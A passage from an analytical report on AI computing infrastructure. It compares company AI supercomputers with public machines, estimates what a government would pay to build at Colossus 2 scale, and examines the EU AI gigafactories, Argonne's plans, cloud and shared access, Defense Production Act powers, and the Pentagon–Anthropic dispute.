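Part of that difference arises because the projection includes only 12 months of growth, although June 2026 was 15 months after its starting point. It multiplies Colossus's 200,000 H100-equivalents in March 2025 by 2.5, the growth for one year. The table shows the result with 15 months of growth, next to the later estimates.

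| Leading system in mid-2026 | H100-equivalents | Number format |
|---|---|---|
| Published projection for June | 500,000 | 16-bit |
| Same growth rate over 15 months | 630,000 | 16-bit |
| Growth rate of company systems over 15 months | 690,000 | 16-bit |
| Epoch AI's estimate for Prometheus, late May (since lowered to 419,000) | 760,000 | 8-bit |
| Colossus 2, mid-June | About 1,100,000 | 8-bit |

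The formats make little difference for recent Nvidia chips. The boundaries may matter more, because the study counts only a single continuous campus, while Epoch AI also groups nearby buildings.

The Colossus 2 figure is Epoch AI's power estimate for 15 June (946 MW) multiplied by the site's usual ratio of computing speed to power. It is more than twice the published projection and about 60% above the company-only trend. The record jumps when a large site opens, so the projection would have looked much closer a few weeks earlier. Still, it was too low, and anyone who used it to plan a public machine would have underestimated the competition.

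### Why companies pulled ahead

Public machines did not fall behind because of slower chips. Pilz and colleagues split the growth of the leading systems into several parts, shown here using each chip's fastest supported format:

| Growth per year, 2019 to March 2025 | Leading company systems | Leading public systems |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.65 times | 1.75 times |
| Number of chips | 1.83 times | 1.11 times |
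| Hardware cost | 2.05 times | 1.38 times |

Speed per chip improved at about the same rate in both sectors. The gap grew because companies bought more chips each year, while the number in the leading public machines hardly changed. The estimated growth factor for the public machines is 1.11, with an interval of 0.89 to 1.38, which is consistent with no growth.

Companies could buy more because they expected to earn the money back. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft had capital expenditures of $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 118% from a year earlier, and that AI revenue has more than kept pace with investment. That spending, not all of it on AI, averaged $2.5 billion a day, enough to cover the cost of El Capitan about every six hours. All of these companies except Microsoft now invest more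 than their operations bring in, so they also depend on outside capital. A laboratory can't finance a machine this way, because its results are mostly free to use and bring in little revenue.

Companies also build new clusters repeatedly, each time with the chips on sale at that point. A national laboratory needs about five years to buy and open a flagship supercomputer. The record for AI supercomputers grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, so it rises almost a hundredfold in that time.

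Public budgets have also grown, but slowly. A 38% annual increase in the hardware cost of the leading machines would be high for most government programmes. Over six years, that rate would multiply the cost about 7-fold, while the companies' rate of 2.05 times a year would multiply it about 74-fold.

### Is AI demand crowding out science machines?

The November 2026 TOP500 list seemed to show that companies are now growing at the expense of public science. It had 27 new systems, the fewest ever "by a wide margin" according to TOP500, and Tom's Hardware reports that the list's combined HPL speed rose just 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflops. ITPro blames the slowdown on hyperscalers' purchases of memory and other components.

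Chip-sales figures strongly support the claim that most new hardware now goes to AI sites that never enter the ranking. The evidence is much weaker for the separate claim that laboratories want machines but cannot get the parts. Neither ITPro nor Tom's Hardware names a laboratory that had to delay or cancel an order because of the shortage.

Some details of the list also fit poorly with a general shortage. In six months, the speed needed for 50th place rose by 12%, and the speed needed to enter the list rose by 7.3%. The number of systems with accelerators increased from 275 to 291, so most of the new systems probably had the kind of chip that AI companies are competing for. Owners of medium-sized machines could evidently still buy these chips.

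The total speed rose by only about 0.8 exaflops, or 4.4%, in November, but the size of the rise depends heavily on timing. South Korea's Hanggang and Oak Ridge's Lux together contributed 0.56 exaflops. In June, LineShine alone had added 2.198 exaflops. If one more machine the size of El Capitan had been ready in November, the total would have risen by about 14%. The organisers, quoted by ITPro, say the next change at the top depends on when the next generation of large systems is ready. Oak Ridge's is not due until 2028, according to The Vanguard USA.

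The list also slowed several times before AI companies were buying on this scale. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* traces a decline in turnover back to 2008. It cites slower chip improvement and buyers who held back spending while they waited for exascale technology. The Next Platform (2015) found growth over the previous two years at an all-time low, and TOP500 (2020) reported the fewest new entries since the list began in 1993. Fewer owners may also be submitting machines. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) described years of waning interest among submitters.

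These older causes cannot easily explain why the latest drop was so sharp. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* counted 45 new systems in November 2025, so the number fell by 40% in a year. A shortage that worsened during 2026 would fit that timing and could delay some orders without stopping all of them.

A change in the chips may also have contributed. A machine now needs 2.857 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic to make the list. A single rack of 72 GB200 GPUs has a peak just above that, although its HPL score would be lower. GB300s have very little 64-bit speed, so an owner would need more than 2,000 of them to reach the same peak. A university could therefore install 1,000 GB300s, equivalent to about 2,500 H100s for AI, and its new machine would be far too slow to make the list, even though nobody had outbid the university for parts.

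This change in chip design is the best-documented way AI demand hurts scientific computing. To show that companies are also taking the parts laboratories need, researchers would have to compare promised and actual delivery dates and find the cause of each delay. Equinox and Doudna, both due in 2026, are good systems to start with.

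## What it would take for a government to build at company scale

To match Colossus 2, a government would need more than half a million chips, a power supply larger than San Diego's, and about $47 billion, not including electricity. Argonne National Laboratory and the European Union have each announced plans for sites of around 100,000 chips, but neither had one running by December 2026.

### The bill

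Epoch AI estimates that a company site costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that, and land, buildings, labour and utility works for the other $12 billion. Epoch applies the same rate to every site because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over the years. Actual costs vary with local wages, tax breaks and the discount a buyer can negotiate.

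For Colossus 2, at 1,246 megawatts (MW), the calculation is:

1.246 GW × $38 billion = $47 billion

About $32 billion of this is for computing and $15 billion is for construction. Using the 946 MW that Epoch AI listed in early November would lower the total to $36 billion. Epoch AI's typical rate of $30 billion per gigawatt applies to facility power, so multiplying it by IT power understates a site's cost by a fifth.

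El Capitan cost about $600 million, and Colossus 2 comes to 79 times as much. But El Capitan's price was for a computer, so a closer comparison is with Colossus 2's $32 billion of computing equipment, which costs 54 times as much as El Capitan and has 33 times its 8-bit speed. On these rough figures, Livermore paid about $13,500 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $22,000 for a site like Colossus 2, so there is no sign that the laboratory overpaid.

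Electricity is a fairly small part of the bill. If the site draws 70% of its capacity on average, it would use about 1,220 MW including cooling, 1.5 times as much as San Diego. At an illustrative price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $750 million a year, which is more than the price of El Capitan.

Replacing the chips costs far more. If the computing equipment lasts five years, it loses $6.5 billion in value each year to wear and obsolescence. The price per watt is nearly flat, so refilling the same halls would cost about as much as filling them the first time, although the new chips would be faster. Over ten years the government would spend about $87 billion on construction, two sets of equipment and electricity, not counting staff, repairs or interest. That averages $8.7 billion a year, 13 times what the National Science Foundation requested for all its AI work in 2027.

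### Chips, power, permits, staff and rules

Money does not guarantee a supply of chips, and the European Commission has used trade diplomacy to try to secure one. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm after a trade deal with the United States. Such letters are usually not firm orders with a quantity and a delivery date. EU law also lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts that several sites could use to buy scarce parts, so that small buyers can bargain as one large buyer.

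The next constraint is the grid connection, where a government has an advantage because it can give its own project priority. Portugal did so in November 2026, when it declared its bid for an EU site a matter of national strategic interest. According to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026), the decision guarantees a connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, or at most 260 MW, if the bid wins. At the server power in SpaceX's filing, 100,000 Blackwell GPUs need about 218 MW of IT power, or 260 to 305 MW with cooling. Portugal's connection would just about cover a site of that size, but Colossus 2 would need nearly seven of them.

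Companies run into the same limits. *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that energy delays led Oracle to invoke a contract clause for events outside a party's control. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that the gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter, also in New Mexico, slipped to February 2027 after the state twice refused its route. A national laboratory can build on its own land, where a federal order to speed up data-centre permits may help it, but such an order may not help with a pipeline whose route a state has to approve.

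Staff are harder to obtain by government order. Engineers on the Swiss machine Alps found that keeping thousands of chips busy on one job takes specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire. Argonne is looking for a long-term private partner to integrate its planned machine. The EU is leaving operation to the winning consortia, although EuroHPC JU requires qualified staff inside the EU to do the critical work, including system administration and disaster recovery.

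Procurement rules can cause the longest delays. A company's board can approve a site and let its managers choose the supplier. For the European sites, 18 countries first had to sign a joint procurement agreement and commit money from their own budgets. Independent experts will then help score the bids, and EuroHPC will offer contracts in order of rank until the EU's money runs out. A government that skipped such rules would save time, but it would also make it easier to hand billions to a favoured company.

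### What the 122 days left out

SpaceXAI reported that it built Colossus 1 in 122 days, while Oak Ridge expects Discovery to take about five years from the request for proposals to the first users. These figures measure different things, so the roughly 15-fold difference between them doesn't mean that the company is 15 times as fast.

The 122 days cover only the first 100,000 chips. According to Epoch AI's dates, the site took over five more months to reach 200,000 H100-equivalents, and it reached its present size only in November 2025. The company started with an empty factory, so it did not have to construct a building, and it ran gas turbines on site while it waited for more power from the grid. It also bought a chip that Nvidia was already selling, so the 122 days do not include the time Nvidia spent designing it.

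A fairer comparison starts when the equipment arrives. El Capitan took 16 months from the start of installation to its first TOP500 entry, about four times as long as Colossus 1. It had fewer than half as many chips, but its design was new. Lux, which used a chip already on sale, took less than 13 months from announcement to first users. A government that wanted to build quickly could copy much of what SpaceXAI did by reusing a building and buying existing chips, but it would have more trouble choosing a supplier without a competition.

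### Argonne's 100,000 GPUs

Argonne National Laboratory announced the 100,000-GPU machine Solstice in October 2025, in *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. In the announcement, the Department of Energy and its partners Nvidia and Oracle said construction would begin immediately. They gave a target date for the much smaller Equinox, but ITPro found none for Solstice.

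Nine months later, on 21 July 2026, Argonne issued a request for information asking companies how to build, run and pay for a centre of the same size. The proposed National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation would have computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that Nvidia had agreed to supply GPUs as an anchor partner, and that Argonne expected the first phase to need at least $6 billion of private finance over 18 months. *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (Washington Technology, 2026) adds that the laboratory wanted to largely avoid using taxpayers' money. Argonne invited outside organisations to co-fund the centre or reserve part of its capacity.

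Epoch AI's model suggests that the $6 billion is plausible as a minimum. A 218 MW cluster of 100,000 Blackwells would cost about $5.7 billion with its servers and network, rising to $8.3 billion once the building and power supply are included. The higher figure is nearly 14 times the price of El Capitan.

Neither Smith nor Washington Technology mentions Solstice, so the centre may be a new plan for the same machine or a second project. Until Argonne clarifies this, it is safer to count the 100,000 GPUs only once when adding up planned capacity. A request for information is also a very early step, normally taken before a buyer invites bids. By 21 August, when replies were due, the laboratory had a chip supplier but was still looking for investors.

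### The EU's AI gigafactories

The European plan is further along on paper. In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* gave EuroHPC the power to support AI gigafactories, which are much larger than its existing AI Factories. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, or promise to buy computing time worth the same amount. Participating countries must at least match the EU's share. The consortium that builds the site pays the rest, including all running costs.

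EuroHPC chose to buy time, so the EU will own none of the chips. In effect, the gigafactories will be private sites with a large public customer. The tender offers contracts for up to seven:

| | Medium sites (up to four) | Large sites (up to three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size, first phase | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum size, second phase | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
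| Most EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money per site, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |

The tender's minimum for a large gigafactory is 100,000 H100-equivalents, which news reports often describe as 100,000 advanced chips. About 39,500 Blackwells would meet that minimum, which is two-fifths of the number planned for Solstice. Consortia may build more at their own expense.

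#### How much the public would pay

If countries only match the EU's contribution, the two together cover 34% of the cost of the computing equipment. That is about 23% of the capital cost of the whole site if equipment makes up about two-thirds of it, as in Epoch AI's model. To receive the EU's maximum of €1 billion, a large site would need €5.9 billion worth of computing equipment, more than the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC gives as a minimum estimate for an entire gigafactory. A site costing €4–5 billion would qualify for roughly €470–580 million from the EU.

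Most of the money is not yet certain either. The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, but the other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that governments have not yet adopted, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). National matching would bring the total to €10 billion. The Commission had originally planned €20 billion, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*.

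ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026) reports that Portugal's government has authorised up to €200 million for computing time between 2027 and 2033 and expects EuroHPC to match it in the first phase. The government puts the total investment in the Portuguese part of a joint bid with Spain for an AI gigafactory at about €4 billion, of which the two public contributions would cover about a tenth.

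Public users get computing time in proportion to what the EU and the countries pay. At 34%, their share of a large site of the minimum size would equal about 34,000 H100s, which is more than JUPITER and less than El Capitan. They could not count on using that share as one block, because the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide a single large allocation when a public project wants to train a very big model.

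#### Bids and delays

In 2025 the Commission expected four or five expressions of interest and received 77, covering 60 locations, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen told reporters in ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Turning that interest into bids has been slow. The original aim was to choose the sites around the end of 2025, and EuroHPC JU later planned to open the call in February 2026 or after. The dates then moved several more times:

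- **30 July 2026:** the call opened, with bids due on 12 November.
- **October:** the deadline moved to 3 December. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived.
- **5 November:** EuroHPC JU gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that countries could finish their budget procedures. Everyone with a draft in the system, including bidders for large sites, had to enter it again.
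- **25 November:** the deadline for large sites moved to 30 December.

The lack of bids in October is weak evidence by itself, because bidders for a contract this size have good reason to wait until the last week. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" and said countries had asked for it so they could arrange finance and contracts.

Several groups are still preparing bids for the EU's AI gigafactories. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* lists the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing as members of one consortium. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes another, which would spread its chips across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, and reports that Deutsche Telekom remains wary of the economics. A Czech bidder, České Radiokomunikace, is already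 building its data centre near Prague and will open it whether or not it wins, so EU money would mostly affect that site's size and who uses it.

The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027, and they must start operating within 18 months of signing a contract. A site with a contract signed in mid-2027 could therefore open as late as the end of 2028, and only at its first-phase size.

### Where 100,000 Blackwells would stand

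A finished site with 100,000 Blackwells would have about 253,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares it with the European plans and with sites running at the end of November 2026.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,600 | Running |
| One large EU gigafactory, minimum final size | 100,000 | Out to tender |
| One building at Abilene | 127,000 | Running |
| All seven EU gigafactories, minimum first phase | 220,000 | Out to tender |
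| 100,000 Blackwells at Argonne | 253,000 | Planned |
| Colossus 1 | 276,000 | Running |
| All seven EU gigafactories, minimum final size | 600,000 | Second phase lacks a budget |
| Abilene | 1,019,000 | Running |
| Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | Running |

Argonne's site would be about a sixth the size of Colossus 2. It would have been the world's largest between February 2025, when Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100-equivalents, and June, when New Carlisle reached 300,000. The department announced Solstice four months later, in October. A centre that opens later would probably use a newer chip and score better. Oracle is already renting out Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin.

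A site this size could still do important work. OpenAI trained and served GPT-6 Astra at Abilene on a system with more than 100,000 Blackwells, according to a company announcement published by Investing News Network, *NVIDIA and Oracle Expand NVIDIA Vera Rubin to Multi-Gigawatt Scale*. The announcement does not give the number of chips used in the main training run, and OpenAI has other sites for its experiments. Even so, to train one very large model, a government needs a system closer in size to Solstice than to Colossus 2, at a fifth to a sixth of Colossus 2's cost.

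### The case for public building

Supporters mainly want control. The Portuguese government argues that a site in the country would keep the processing of its most sensitive data under national control. In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, supports gigafactories so that European businesses and researchers do not depend solely on foreign providers. Its members would be among the customers, so they have an interest in the outcome as well as knowledge of the problem.

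Public sites can also serve users a commercial operator would turn away. Under the EU regulation, the EU's share of computing time is free for public bodies and small companies' innovation projects, and EuroHPC may give some of it to teams that develop open frontier models. Argonne wants universities and medical centres to form a consortium and share more computing than any of them could obtain alone. A laboratory that owns its machine can insist on fast 64-bit arithmetic, which companies have little reason to buy.

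These arguments support a public site large enough for its users' work, but not necessarily one as large as the biggest company campus. Most of the $39 billion cost difference between Argonne's plan and Colossus 2 would buy capacity to serve commercial customers, which a government does not have.

### The case against, and some replies

The equipment ages quickly. If the $5.7 billion of computing equipment in a 100,000-Blackwell site lasts five years, it loses about $3 million in value a day, whether or not anyone uses it. But a machine can remain useful after it falls far down the ranking. Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1 in May 2026, when the site was well over a year old, and American researchers can still apply for time on the type of chip that Summit used in 2018. Building in two phases also helps, because the second set of chips will be newer. The EU has a different problem, because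 it plans to agree a price for about five years and could end up paying more than the market rate if computing gets cheaper.

Idle capacity is a more serious risk. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites industry experts who say that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object to the tender's even split between training and use, saying that demand is closer to 30% training and 70% use. The split is a smaller obstacle than they suggest, because it applies only to the time that public bodies buy from medium sites, and later contracts can change it.

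Sofokleous10's *Η Ελλάδα στις χώρες που διεκδικούν τα AI gigafactories της ΕΕ* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official rejected the worry about demand, saying that users had already saturated the existing infrastructure. However, start-ups and small companies use the existing AI Factories for free, so long queues there are good evidence that researchers and start-ups need more computing, but not that they would pay enough to keep a commercial site in business. EuroHPC's requirement that bidders show letters of intent or contracts from customers is a better test. If a gigafactory stands half empty, its private owners will bear most of the loss, which protects taxpayers and probably helps explain why investors are hesitating.

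The hardest objection to answer is that a public site would depend on the same suppliers as the companies. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, notes that the chips will still be American. A Commission official accepted that Nvidia dominates the market but expected a wider choice of suppliers by the time the sites need upgrading. EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase but does not require them.

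Even the customers may be the same. Open Future notes that American cloud companies may rent much of a gigafactory's capacity, and that the services they sell from it can be exempt from the EU's sovereignty conditions. EuroHPC does screen the users of that capacity, and bidders that start with a few large customers must explain how they will find more European customers.

A government that owned its chips could keep using them if a supplier stopped selling to it or a cloud company ended a contract. It would still need the supplier for spare parts, software updates and, after about five years, new chips. The EU will not have even this protection under the current tender, because it is buying time on chips that someone else owns.

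## What governments can use without owning it

A government can get computing power without buying chips, as the EU plans to do at its gigafactories. It can rent from a cloud company, share a machine with a company, pay to use a finished AI model, or order a company to serve it before other customers. The times in the table are approximate.

| Kind of access | What the government controls | How fast it can start | Who can refuse |
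|---|---|---|---|
| Rented cloud capacity | Its own software and data, within the provider's terms | Days for a few chips; longer for a large cluster, unless one is free | The provider, or the provider's home government |
| Shared machine | Its share of the hours, and daily operation if it runs the site | About a year if someone has to build the machine | The partner, until it signs |
| Finished model | The questions and data it enters | Days or weeks after signing a contract | The developer |
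| Priority order | Its place in the queue | At once on paper; later if the company goes to court | The company, on limited grounds, or a judge |

### Renting cloud capacity

A cloud customer pays by the hour for chips, electricity and maintenance, and runs its own software. Whether renting costs less than building depends mainly on how many hours the customer needs. Under Epoch AI's cost model, a site with 100,000 Blackwell GPUs costs about $8.3 billion, and five years of electricity would add roughly $0.7 billion. If the chips run constantly for those five years, the total is about $2 per GPU-hour, before staff and repairs. A government that would keep the chips busy all the time should hesitate to rent at much more than that. One that needs them for a single three-month training run would pay about $880 million even at $4 per GPU-hour, about a tenth of the cost of building.

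Large customers can get computing capacity quickly if a suitable site already exists, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it took over Colossus 1. A government could sign the same kind of contract, but only if an owner has that much capacity free and prefers the government to its other customers.

The provider keeps control of the hardware and can stop the service on whatever grounds the contract allows. If the provider is foreign, its government may also be able to force it to stop the service. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI now sell "sovereign" services that address this worry, for example by keeping data and operations inside the customer's country. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these services can increase domestic control over infrastructure and data, but often change how a country depends on the supplier instead of ending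 that dependence.

The Pentagon wants to own more of the AI computing it uses. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the Trump administration's 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, almost exactly the estimated cost of Colossus 2. The request depends on a separate budget bill that House appropriators have criticised as a risky way to fund defence.

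### Sharing Lux with AMD

Lux, the AI machine at Oak Ridge, belongs to a partnership in which the Department of Energy and AMD both invest. HPE, which built the servers, contributed another $37 million in kind, according to TechRadar. The laboratory runs the machine for the department and sets its security rules, which are the same as Frontier's and allow work on export-controlled data.

The Genesis Mission has half of Lux's 3.5 million yearly node-hours. At eight GPUs per node, that is 14 million GPU-hours, or about 1,600 GPUs running all year. At 8-bit precision, those GPUs are equivalent to about 4,100 H100s, three times the number of H100-class chips in the federal systems behind NAIRR.

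Sources differ slightly on who will use the other half of the machine's time. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that it will be available to AMD, while Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes it as reserved for paid access by public and private partners. AMD will use some of those hours for development and testing, and will offer a portion to new partners of its own. In both accounts, the department has given up this half in exchange for AMD's investment.

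A paying customer must buy at least 175,000 node-hours per six months, so five customers buying the minimum would fill the paid half. Customers can spread the hours out or use them in bursts, so the minimum purchase would cover 40 nodes running continuously for six months, or 400 nodes (3,200 GPUs) for 18 days. At 40% utilisation, the 18-day burst would provide about three-quarters of the computing that the Apertus model needed.

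Paid projects can start in any month and run for up to five years. These commitments limit what the government can do in an emergency. The department runs Lux and could physically stop any job, but half of its hours are promised to others, and the department would presumably have to renegotiate or break an agreement to take them back.

### What the Genesis Mission's $2.5 billion counts

At a supercomputing conference in Chicago in November 2026, Energy Under Secretary Darío Gil said that the Genesis Mission had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in its first year. He said the projects had secured $2.5 billion in "partner computing resources and technology contributions" (MeriTalk, 2026), an average of $8.4 million per project.

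The wording covers much more than computing time. A Google representative at the same event offered support ranging from computing to finished tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Licences for such tools may have a high list price but cost the company little to provide, and they add no chips to a public total.

The $2.5 billion probably covers several years, includes a lot of software and services, or both. If it all went to cloud time at $2 to $4 per GPU-hour, it would pay for between 71,000 and 143,000 GPUs running for a year. That is 45 to 90 times Genesis's half of Lux, and about as many chips as Argonne hopes to install with private finance.

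Some of the $2.5 billion could also duplicate capacity counted elsewhere. If the figure includes AMD's investment in Lux, adding it to Lux's own hours would count the same machine twice. "Secured" may also mean only promised, like the cloud time for NAIRR that companies later paused. The figure does not belong in a total of chips unless the GPU-hours, chip type, period covered and amount already delivered are known.

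### Buying the use of finished models

A government may not need a cluster if a company has already trained a model that can do the work the government needs. The company has paid for the training, so the government pays only for use. This can also be the fastest way to get the most advanced capabilities, because an agency can start as soon as it has a contract and a secure connection.

The US and British governments gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, without having to train a comparable model. The US National Security Agency was using it in April 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and British agencies had access through the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 organisations because it considered it too dangerous for wider release.

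However, the developer decides what the model will do and who may use it. Anthropic made a version called Claude Gov for national security work. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* explains that Claude Gov's terms allowed uses forbidden to civilian customers, such as analysing lawfully collected foreign intelligence, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

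A buyer also depends on the seller having enough chips. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to the expansion over security and computing capacity. It would have given about 120 organisations access in total. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that White House AI adviser David Sacks and others believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic replied that computing was "not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

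Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 became public that same month. The deal could mean that the officials were right about a shortage, or that Anthropic already had a solution. Either way, the government was trying to influence who else could use a private company's model, and the reports mention no formal order.

### Ordering a company to give priority

The main US law for this is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates powers that news reports often treat as one:

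- **Priority:** the president can require a company to fill a government order before its other orders. Agencies use this regularly for defence purchases, including software and IT services.
- **Forced acceptance:** the president can require a company to take on a contract that it would rather refuse.
- **Allocation:** the president can control how companies distribute materials, services and facilities. The government rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War, but has barely used the power since.

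The priority power is the best fit for computing. The government could order a cloud company that sells GPU time to the public to run a government job first. The government would still have to pay, and it would not own the chips. The order would not add capacity, so another customer would have to wait.

Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for a product it does not supply or a service it does not perform. It may also refuse a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. These exceptions could matter at the largest AI campuses. For example, Meta is the only listed user of Prometheus, so it might argue that renting out those chips is not a service it performs. The government might avoid that argument by using its allocation power, which explicitly covers facilities, but courts have had little chance to define that power's limits.

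The law also requires the president to make two findings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The first is that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. The second is that the government cannot meet its needs in another way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. AI chips are scarce enough to make the first finding plausible. The second would be harder to defend if a cloud company had capacity for sale.

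A bill to renew the law would also limit these powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, so the new limit might restrain them less than it appears to.

The powers are also temporary, and were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December, and National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026) reports that Trump signed the stopgap law on 2 September. The administration was still using the DPA to raise fuel production in late October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). The Congressional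 Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists a few sections that never lapse, but the priority power is not among them. Any plan that relies on priority orders therefore depends on Congress continuing to renew the law.

### The threat against Anthropic

In 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) requiring AI companies to report on their training and safety tests, which Trump later repealed. The Pentagon went much further on 24 February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to allow unrestricted military use of its model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut ties, or use the DPA to make it adapt the model to military needs.

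Hegseth was demanding different terms of use rather than priority over other customers, which made the legal case much less certain. Rozenshtein considers two versions of the demand. If the Pentagon wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions, it could argue that the product was unchanged, and the broad wording of the allocation power would help it. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Requiring the company to retrain the model would look much more like ordering a new product, and would also raise free speech questions.

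Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said the government had never used the law to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the law this way would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument that Congress, the courts and elected leaders should decide what the military may do, rather than a supplier through its contract.

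Anthropic refused, and the government excluded the company rather than compelling it to comply. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). The long phase-out suggests that even the Pentagon cannot quickly replace a model it relies on. The NSA's use of Mythos came to light less than two months after Trump's order.

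In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. In August a federal court in California struck one down, finding that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the Washington case defines a supply chain risk more broadly and does not require hostile intent.

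The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov once it was running. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the appeals court nevertheless found a risk, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, any government that runs a company's model on its own servers still depends on the company.

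Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, nearly nine months after the three-day ultimatum, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

This case is weak evidence about how an order for ordinary cloud time would turn out, because such an order would have a firmer legal basis. It is better evidence that threats do not always work. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the ultimatum, but they may simply have had fewer objections.

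### Territory, provider and chips

All these options become more complicated when the computers, their owner and the chipmaker come under different governments. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), divide control of AI computing into three levels: where the data centres are, which country their owners come from, and which country the chip suppliers come from.

**Territory** gives a government its ordinary legal powers over a site. The government can inspect and tax the buildings, refuse a permit, cut off the electricity or even seize the equipment. It can therefore shut down a foreign company's data centre, but may be unable to keep it running, because the company has the passwords, the software and the trained staff.

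A provider's home government may order the company to drop a customer in another country. American and Chinese laws can also require companies to hand over data stored abroad.

**The chip supplier's nationality** matters through export controls. The supplier's government can block sales of new chips and spare parts, and perhaps software updates.

These forms of control work at different speeds. A cloud provider can lock out a customer within minutes. A ban on chip sales leaves existing machines running but hurts more each year as parts fail and competitors buy newer models.

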